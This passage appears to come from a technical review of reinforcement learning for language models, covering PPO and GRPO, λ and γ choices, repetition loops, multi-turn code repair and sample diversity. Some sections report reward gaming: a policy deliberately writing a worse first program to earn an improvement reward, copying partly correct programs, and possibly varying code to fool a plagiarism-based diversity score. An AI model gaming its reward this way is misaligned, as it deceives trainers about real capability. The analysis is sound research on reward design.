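They traced the failure to two causes. The first is the common practice of starting the value model from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses. The value model therefore gives unfinished text low scores, and its predictions rise as a response proceeds. GAE counts each rise as a better result than expected. Early tokens have more rises ahead of them, so their advantages come out too high, and the policy learns to write shorter responses.

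The second cause is that the value model was also trained on targets calculated with λ = 0.95. The final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 places from the end, so predictions for most of a long response barely reflect that reward.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions were reasonable. After this, the collapse in length stopped. They then used λ = 1 for the value model and a separate λ for the policy. With both changes, accuracy on the AIME rose from 5.6 percent under ordinary PPO to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

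They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1. The last column shows results on competition programming problems:

| λ for the policy | AIME solved | Codeforces solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 8.4% |

Hu and colleagues found the reverse. Reward rose faster and more steadily with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95, and response length collapsed at 0.95. One likely reason is that their PPO formula has a single λ, so at 0.95 the value model would also have learned from weakened rewards. Another is their large batch of 8,192 responses per step, which they argue averages out the extra noise from λ = 1.

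*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly fits the second explanation. Its PPO runs used only four or eight mathematics problems. Training was stable with λ below 1 and either slower or unstable with λ = 1. However, the reward stayed at −0.5 throughout the unstable run, so the problems may have been too hard for the model.

None of these comparisons of λ reports how often responses repeated themselves. They show effects on accuracy, reward and length.

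### Loops with and without a value model

Hu and colleagues measured repetition when they compared PPO with GRPO. Their Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes on mathematics and general reasoning problems. It used plain PPO with γ = 1, λ = 1, no KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 48.1 percent of AIME 2024 problems and 92.2 percent of MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which started from the same base model, scored 47.0 and 91.6 percent after ten times as many training steps.

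In the 7-billion-parameter setting, GRPO broke down at around step 240. Its reward became unstable, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit and the average repetition score both rose sharply to 1.0, meaning that practically every response looped until it was cut off. Under PPO, both measures stayed low and the reward remained stable over about 400 steps.

Discounting can't explain this difference between PPO and GRPO, because PPO used γ = 1 and GRPO gives every token in a response the same undiscounted advantage. Division by response length is also unlikely to explain it, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in the Open-Reasoner-Zero PPO code. The main remaining difference between the methods is PPO's value model, although Hu and colleagues plot only one curve for each method.

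They found that the value model usually predicted lower rewards for repetitive text than for coherent text. For most of training, PPO's average advantage across all tokens after the start of a loop was also more negative than the one GRPO would have assigned to the same tokens. They concluded that the value model detects repetition and so allows PPO to penalize it more strongly.

The measurements are useful, but the first does not explain the second. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the predicted value. If a looping response fails and gets a reward of 0, a prediction of 0.6 gives an advantage of −0.6 and a prediction of 0.1 gives −0.1, so a lower prediction inside the loop weakens the penalty. If the verifier accepts the response and the reward is 1, the lower prediction raises the advantage from 0.4 to 0.9 and reinforces the loop more strongly.

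Loops may tend to occur on hard problems, which could explain the more negative average. GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero when all 64 answers to a problem fail, and gives each failure just −0.13 when only one succeeds. PPO still penalizes a failed answer whenever the value model had predicted some chance of success. Hu and colleagues also normalize PPO's advantages across the batch, which could change the comparison.

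Other work suggests that GRPO's single baseline per prompt is too coarse for long responses. The MiniCPM RL Team attributes instability when training small models on very long reasoning to this coarse baseline and to poor training data. Its JustRL II method keeps GRPO's groups but adds a value model to assign credit to individual tokens.

However, a value model does not always justify the extra computation it requires. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that GRPO improved relative to PPO as batch size increased in two simulated control tasks. The comparison uses each run's best validation score, so it would not show whether a run later collapsed. The result therefore does not conflict with the breakdown Hu and colleagues saw at a large batch size.

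### The missing test on code

No published code experiment appears to vary a per-token γ and measure repetition. One reason is that most recent code training uses GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage and so cannot apply such a discount. *GEM* (2025) discounts between turns and uses a different method, partly because GRPO does not support this.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of code training with a modified GRPO, handles repetition differently. It excludes some responses that reach the length limit from the update, but keeps those that have a wrong answer or whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128. Truncated loops of that kind therefore keep their advantage, which is usually negative. Taken literally, the check detects only loops whose repeated unit has a length that divides 128, so it would catch a repeated 4-token line but miss a 5-token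 one.

The arithmetic suggests some of the mathematics results would carry over to code with long reasoning. Suppose a model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token program that passes. At γ = 0.999 for correctness, the first token of the program gets 61 percent of the reward and the first token of the reasoning gets 0.15 percent. The first token of a 200-token program written without reasoning would get 82 percent, so the same discount would do far less damage.

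A low γ for the repetition penalty could be more useful in code than in mathematics, because repetition detectors raise more false alarms on code. In the previous section's example, copying a 300-token draft into the final answer led to a total penalty of 15. At γ = 1, the full −15 would also count against all the reasoning before the copy. At γ = 0.99, the return from the penalty is −4.8 at the first copied token and about −0.2 at a token 300 places earlier. The penalty would still discourage the legitimate copy, but it would affect much less of the reasoning.

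*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) assigns credit in code more directly. Its version of PPO traces feedback, such as a warning from a code checker, to the tokens responsible. It spreads the unit test result evenly over the program's tokens and gives nothing to tokens outside the program. A sentence repeated after the program would therefore have no test reward after it, whereas GRPO would reinforce it along with the code. Repeated tokens before or inside the program could still get credit.

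With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model improved from 46.0 to 65.3 percent on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. These results compare the model before and after training, so they do not isolate the effect of placing rewards on particular tokens. They also do not measure repetition.

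## Repeated programs across turns and samples

When a model revises its code over several turns, trainers usually apply the discount factor γ once per turn. γ and the reward function together affect how much return a policy can get by resubmitting the same program. Independent samples for one prompt can also repeat each other, but γ has no effect on that repetition.

### How often models hand in the same program

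Small models often repeat a program even before reinforcement training. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B write a program and then correct it, without telling it whether the program was right. When the second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93 percent of cases, with an edit distance of at most 0.05, where 0 means no change. For Gemini-1.5-Flash the figure was 32 percent. Self-correction raised Qwen's accuracy on the MBPP exercises only from 43.8 to 44.6 percent.

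This copying may also have made training collapse. Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe, an existing method that rewards the second program and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first close to what the original model would write. The penalty term grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to the two programs being almost the same, so that restricting changes to the first also restricted changes to the second. A version they had fine-tuned to write two different programs did not collapse under the same method. But they had also overfitted that version to the training problems, using corrections written by Gemini, so it differed in more than its tendency to copy.

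As the first section described, Gehring and colleagues found that their Llama models made larger edits after reinforcement training. Their reward comes only at the end, so a copy of a wrong program costs nothing directly, but it uses up one of three turns. The solve rates on competition problems fit this:

| Model | Three independent programs | Three successive programs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
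| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the smaller model did slightly better when it started over each time than when it could see its failed program and the error. After training, both models did much better with successive programs.

Larger edits could mean better repairs or just more varied guesses. To tell these apart, Gehring and colleagues replaced the error messages with ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then solved fewer problems in a single attempt, and the drop grew with the number of turns, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded fell only slightly. So the models use the feedback, but part of the gain comes from trying something different each turn.

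### A reward for two turns

Cho and colleagues replaced SCoRe's penalty with a reward for the whole two-turn attempt:

R = (r₂ − r₁) + γ·r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two programs. This γ is not an ordinary discount factor, since it multiplies the earlier score instead of the later one. Cho and colleagues score each program by the share of tests it passes. With a simple 1 for right and 0 for wrong, there are four possible sequences:

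| First program | Second program | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

At γ = 0, a policy that solves the problem at once and keeps its program gets no more reward than one that fails twice. A policy can get a reward of 1 by writing a wrong program first and then the right one. Cho and colleagues found that training often taught the policy to increase the difference between the two programs by making the first one worse.

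At γ = 1, the first program's score cancels out, so only the second program's score counts. The two programs became closely tied, and the model did not learn to correct itself. In this setting, a policy can get the full reward by writing its best program twice, so the reward does not encourage it to save a different approach for the second turn. Cho and colleagues also tried γ = 2, which adds the two scores, and training became unstable.

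They settled on γ = 0.5. This weakens the incentive to hide a correct program but doesn't remove it, because a wrong program followed by a correct one earns 1, while two correct programs earn 0.5. Hiding works only if the policy can reliably write a correct program on the second turn. In the trained Qwen model, the second program was correct about 20 percent of the time after a wrong first program and about 96 percent of the time after a correct one. On the pass-or-fail scale, a wrong start was therefore worth about 0.20 on average and a correct start about 0.46. First-turn accuracy also shows no sign of hiding, since it rose from 9.0 percent before this training to 45.0 percent after it.

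Once the first program exists, γ no longer affects what the policy should do next, because only r₂ can still change. At every γ, copying a wrong program earns the same reward as writing a new one that is equally wrong. The reward therefore discourages copying only because a new program might pass.

After training, the model solved 54.2 percent of MBPP problems by the second turn, compared with 48.6 percent for a run that trained only the second turn. The share of problems that went from wrong to right was also higher, at 11.0 percent compared with 4.0 percent. Cho and colleagues do not report the edit distance after this training, so it is unknown how many wrong programs the model still copied.

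### Paying for improvement

Partial credit makes copying safer. If a program passes 60 percent of its tests, handing it in again keeps that score, while a rewrite might lose it. Chen and colleagues found in early experiments that a reward equal to the pass rate led models to keep producing partly correct programs. They switched to the stepped reward described in the first section and added an improvement term:

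0.1 × (pass rate of the new program − best pass rate so far)

A copy of the best earlier program gets 0 from this term, and a copy of a worse one gets a negative amount. The copy still earns the stepped reward for correctness, though. If the best program so far passes 60 percent of the tests, the rewards are as follows, leaving out the part for format:

| New program passes | Correctness | Improvement | Total |
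|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (a copy) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.0 (the maximum) |
| 40% | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Suppose a rewrite either passes every test or drops to a 40 percent pass rate. On average, it gets a higher reward than copying if it succeeds more than about 22 percent of the time. If the correctness reward were the pass rate itself, it would have to succeed about 35 percent of the time. Most of the protection against copying therefore comes from the steps in the correctness reward, and the improvement term adds little.

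The training method weakens the improvement term further. Chen and colleagues collect the earlier turns in advance, and all 16 programs in each GRPO group continue the same unfinished attempt. The best earlier pass rate is therefore the same for all 16, and subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from a small effect of the maximum of 1. The improvement term then only adds a bonus of a tenth of the pass rate. If the other 15 programs pass no tests, the copy still gets the highest advantage, and the update makes copying more likely.

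This method ignores later turns, which amounts to setting γ = 0. Chen and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a poor program does limited harm in this task, since the policy can usually repair it in the next turn. After training on at most three turns, their Qwen3 8B model solved 46.6 percent of development problems at the first attempt and 56.9 percent by turn 8. Before this training stage, the same model went from 43.3 to 48.7 percent. These solve rates show that later turns became more useful, but Chen and colleagues did not count repeated programs.

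They also trained models to resist the false feedback described in the first section, by adding results from tests with swapped answers to the training data. The resulting Qwen3 model's score rose from 47.7 to 50.5 percent over eight turns of partly false feedback, while the version without this data got worse. On a separate benchmark with ordinary feedback, it scored slightly worse, at 37.4 percent compared with 38.0, perhaps because it had become more reluctant to change its code. A policy can thus learn something about when to keep its program, which it would not learn from a flat penalty on copies.

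### Kernels that earn their score again

The reward that Baronio and colleagues used for GPU kernels does not correct for copies. It is a discounted sum of scores in which a resubmitted kernel earns its full score again. They first considered two simpler schemes. One gave each turn only its own score, so early kernels got no credit for leading to fast ones later. The other gave every turn the best score of the whole attempt, regardless of what that turn contributed.

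They then compared two ways of combining the scores from a given turn onward: adding them up after discounting, or taking the largest discounted score. An invented example shows what each does to copying. A policy has a correct kernel with a score of 0.8 and three turns left. It can hand in the same kernel three times, or it can try a rewrite that fails twice and then scores 1.5. The returns at the first of these three turns are:

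| Rule | Same kernel three times | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Only the maximum with γ = 0.8 favours the rewrite. Yet in the experiment, the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, despite a weaker first turn than the others. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. Baronio and colleagues measured correctness and speed, not repeated kernels. If their policies copied more under the sum, they still benefited most from extra turns. Failed rewrites may also have been less common, or shorter, than in the example.

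Their method calculates advantages by comparing all outputs for a task, whichever turn they come from, so identical programs can get different advantages. If every attempt produces the same kernel, with a reward of 0.8, in all four turns, the returns at γ = 0.4 are 1.30, 1.25, 1.12 and 0.80, falling because fewer turns remain. After normalisation, the advantages are 0.94, 0.68, 0.02 and −1.63. The update then encourages the kernel in the first turn and discourages it in the last. This might have contributed to the junk that appeared first in the last turn of their run, although nobody has tested that.

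In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues remove this effect by comparing each output only with outputs from the same turn of other attempts. A correct kernel scores 1 plus its speed relative to the reference, with the speed part capped at 3. If a policy writes a correct kernel in the first of three turns and copies it in the other two, its first-turn return with γ = 1 is three times the kernel's score.

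Liu and colleagues also trained a model with γ = 0, so that each kernel was rewarded only for its own score. The share of first-turn kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference was substantially lower than with γ = 1. They attribute this to the loss of credit for later turns, which had encouraged good early kernels. That does not fully explain why first kernels would get worse when rewarded only for their own quality. Another possible reason is that the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. With γ = 1, a good first kernel followed by equally good ones has up to three times the advantage it would have with γ = 0, so the first turn weighs more in the update. The test measured task performance and did not count repeated kernels.

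### Agents that repeat failed actions

Coding agents search files, run commands and edit code over dozens of steps, so they can repeat actions as well as programs. Several recent studies count these repeats in finished agents but do not compare the same agent before and after reinforcement training.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) has the strictest count, though it tests an agent on text games and similar tasks instead of coding. It counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Repeats made up 48, 88 and 77 percent of all steps in the failed tasks of its three benchmarks. But the agent still completed 14 of the 44 household tasks in which it repeated steps.

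*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to 2,500 attempts at fixing real software bugs by five combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenCode with GLM-5. The rules flag patterns such as repeated searches for the same evidence and repeated reading of the same files. Search loops were the most stable warning sign across the data. Shu and colleagues treat them mainly as a sign that a task is hard, not as the cause of a particular failure.

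*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites Bouzenia and Pradel's study of three coding agents, which repeated cycles of actions without adapting in their failed attempts. Hard tasks could produce both the cycles and the failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a similar problem with length. Longer attempts fail more often overall, but in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 attempts, the relation reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. A count of repeated actions needs the same control before it can show that looping causes failure.

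### Why reinforcement favours a few programs

Duplicate samples come from the basic arithmetic of the update. Imagine a policy that chooses among whole programs and has one adjustable score for each. Program A is right and has probability 0.3, program B is also right and has probability 0.1, and all others are wrong. If a right program earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward J is 0.4, and the expected change in each program's score is proportional to

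pᵢ · (rᵢ − J)

This is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. A gains more only because the policy already writes it more often. After an update with a step size of 1, A is 3.4 times as likely as B instead of 3 times, and the gap continues to widen. Sampling adds to the gap because B is absent from about two thirds of groups of four samples, and the update cannot reinforce a program that was not sampled.

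Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, measured whether reinforcement training makes code samples more alike. They trained three models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of programming problems and compared the samples using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores changes to variable names and formatting. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between two samples for the same problem. Reinforcement training on correctness alone lowered the score in 57 percent of 2,745 comparisons and raised it in 36 percent. It therefore tended to produce more near-duplicates, but the average change in the score was small, −0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

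### What pass@k shows

Most studies report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the tests, rather than comparing the programs themselves. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A policy that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@1 of 50 percent and an average pass@10 of 99.9 percent. A policy that always solves the first problem and never the second averages 50 percent on both measures.

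A pass@k curve that flattens as k grows can be a sign that a policy keeps repeating the same wrong approaches. But pass@k doesn't measure duplication, because a policy that writes the same correct program every time gets a perfect score.

Gehring and colleagues found that reinforcement training helped less when they drew more samples. It raised the 70B model's solve rate from 27.5 to 40.1 percent with a single three-turn attempt, but only from 50.3 to 54.5 percent with a budget of 100 programs, from which they selected 10. They interpret this as further evidence that reinforcement training reduces diversity. But this is weak evidence about duplicates, because gains can also shrink when a model with a large budget already solves most of the problems it can. Their models may well have become more varied between turns and less varied between attempts.

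Baronio and colleagues compared two models that write kernels, one trained on single turns and one on multiple turns. They gave both models eight turns per attempt and plotted the speed of the best kernel against the number of parallel attempts. The single-turn model's curve flattened and was less steep than the untrained model's. The multi-turn model's curve was steeper than both of the others and kept rising.

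They also divided a fixed budget of 128 kernels per task in three ways. The figures are average speeds relative to the reference, using the fastest correct kernel for each task and 0 if there was none:

| Model | 128 attempts of 1 turn | 32 attempts of 4 turns | 16 attempts of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained QwQ-32B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Trained on single turns | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Trained on several turns | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

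The single-turn model is slightly ahead only when there are no further turns. Baronio and colleagues think it learned to avoid risky optimisations because a nearly correct kernel scores 0 and cannot be repaired. That would narrow the range of kernels the model writes. With several turns, a risky first kernel can still lead to a fast one. Baronio and colleagues did not compare the kernels with each other, so it is only a guess that near-duplicates cause the flat curve.

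### Training for pass@k

Instead of rewarding each right program, a trainer can reward the group for containing at least one. Le Bronnec and colleagues describe the resulting advantage for sample i:

Aᵢ = (best reward in the group) − (best reward in the group without sample i)

With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct program gets an advantage of 1. With rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, every advantage is 0, because removing either correct program leaves the other. In a group of k samples, a correct program gets credit only if all the others fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the probability that a sample is correct. For k = 4, this is 0.73 when p is 0.1 and 0.001 when p is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the policy rarely solves and stops strengthening solutions it already finds often. It does not directly reward variety, since two different correct programs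 get no more credit than two identical ones.

The experiments used a version of this formula that centres the advantages. They also tested *PKPO*, which samples a larger group and averages the advantage over all subsets of size k. Across all models and problem sets, the simpler method raised the diversity score in 67 percent of comparisons and PKPO did so in 60 percent.

More diversity did not always mean more solved problems. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B on TACO, a set of competition problems. The last row shows results for a method that penalizes duplicates directly.

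| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 25.2% | 40.8% | 51.2% | 0.37 |
| Pass@k | 15.7% | 35.1% | 49.7% | 0.47 |
| PKPO | 20.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% | 0.45 |
| Correctness and a duplicate penalty | 26.5% | 46.7% | 59.0% | 0.63 |

The simpler pass@k method made samples more varied but solved no more problems than training for correctness alone, even with 100 samples. PKPO did better with 10 or 100 samples but worse with one. Results also varied between runs. In the main experiment, which had one run per method, the simpler method had reached a pass@100 of 55.4 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for correctness alone.

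### Penalizing duplicates directly

The penalty in the last row adds the diversity score to the reward for correctness. Each sample's diversity advantage is the group's diversity score minus the score the group would have without that sample. Suppose two of a group's three programs are identical and the third has no similarity to either. The average similarity between pairs is 1/3, so the diversity score is 2/3. Without the third program the score would be 0, so that program gets a diversity advantage of +2/3. Without one of the copies the score would be 1, so each copy gets −1/3.

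An incorrect program can earn the diversity reward as easily as a correct one. When Le Bronnec and colleagues removed the correctness reward, diversity rose quickly and the solve rate collapsed. With both rewards, the correct programs also became more diverse in most settings, so the added diversity did not come only from incorrect programs.

The duplicate penalty increased diversity and pass@100 more than raising the sampling temperature did. For the 4B model trained on correctness alone, going from temperature 1 to 2 on MBPP raised the diversity score from 0.30 to 0.42 and pass@100 from 90.0 to 92.4 percent, but lowered pass@1. With the duplicate penalty, the same model reached a diversity score of 0.82 and a pass@100 of 99.3 percent at temperature 1.

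The 8B model's diversity of 0.93 on MBPP is a little suspicious for such short exercises, since it means that two solutions to the same basic problem were only 7 percent similar on average. Many of these exercises have one obvious solution, so the policy may have learned to vary its code in ways that lower JPlag's similarity score but that a programmer would consider pointless. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that neither the responses nor the extracted programs had become noticeably longer, which rules out padding, the crudest way to satisfy the penalty. But a policy could also swap a loop for a comprehension, or reorder independent statements, without adding any length.
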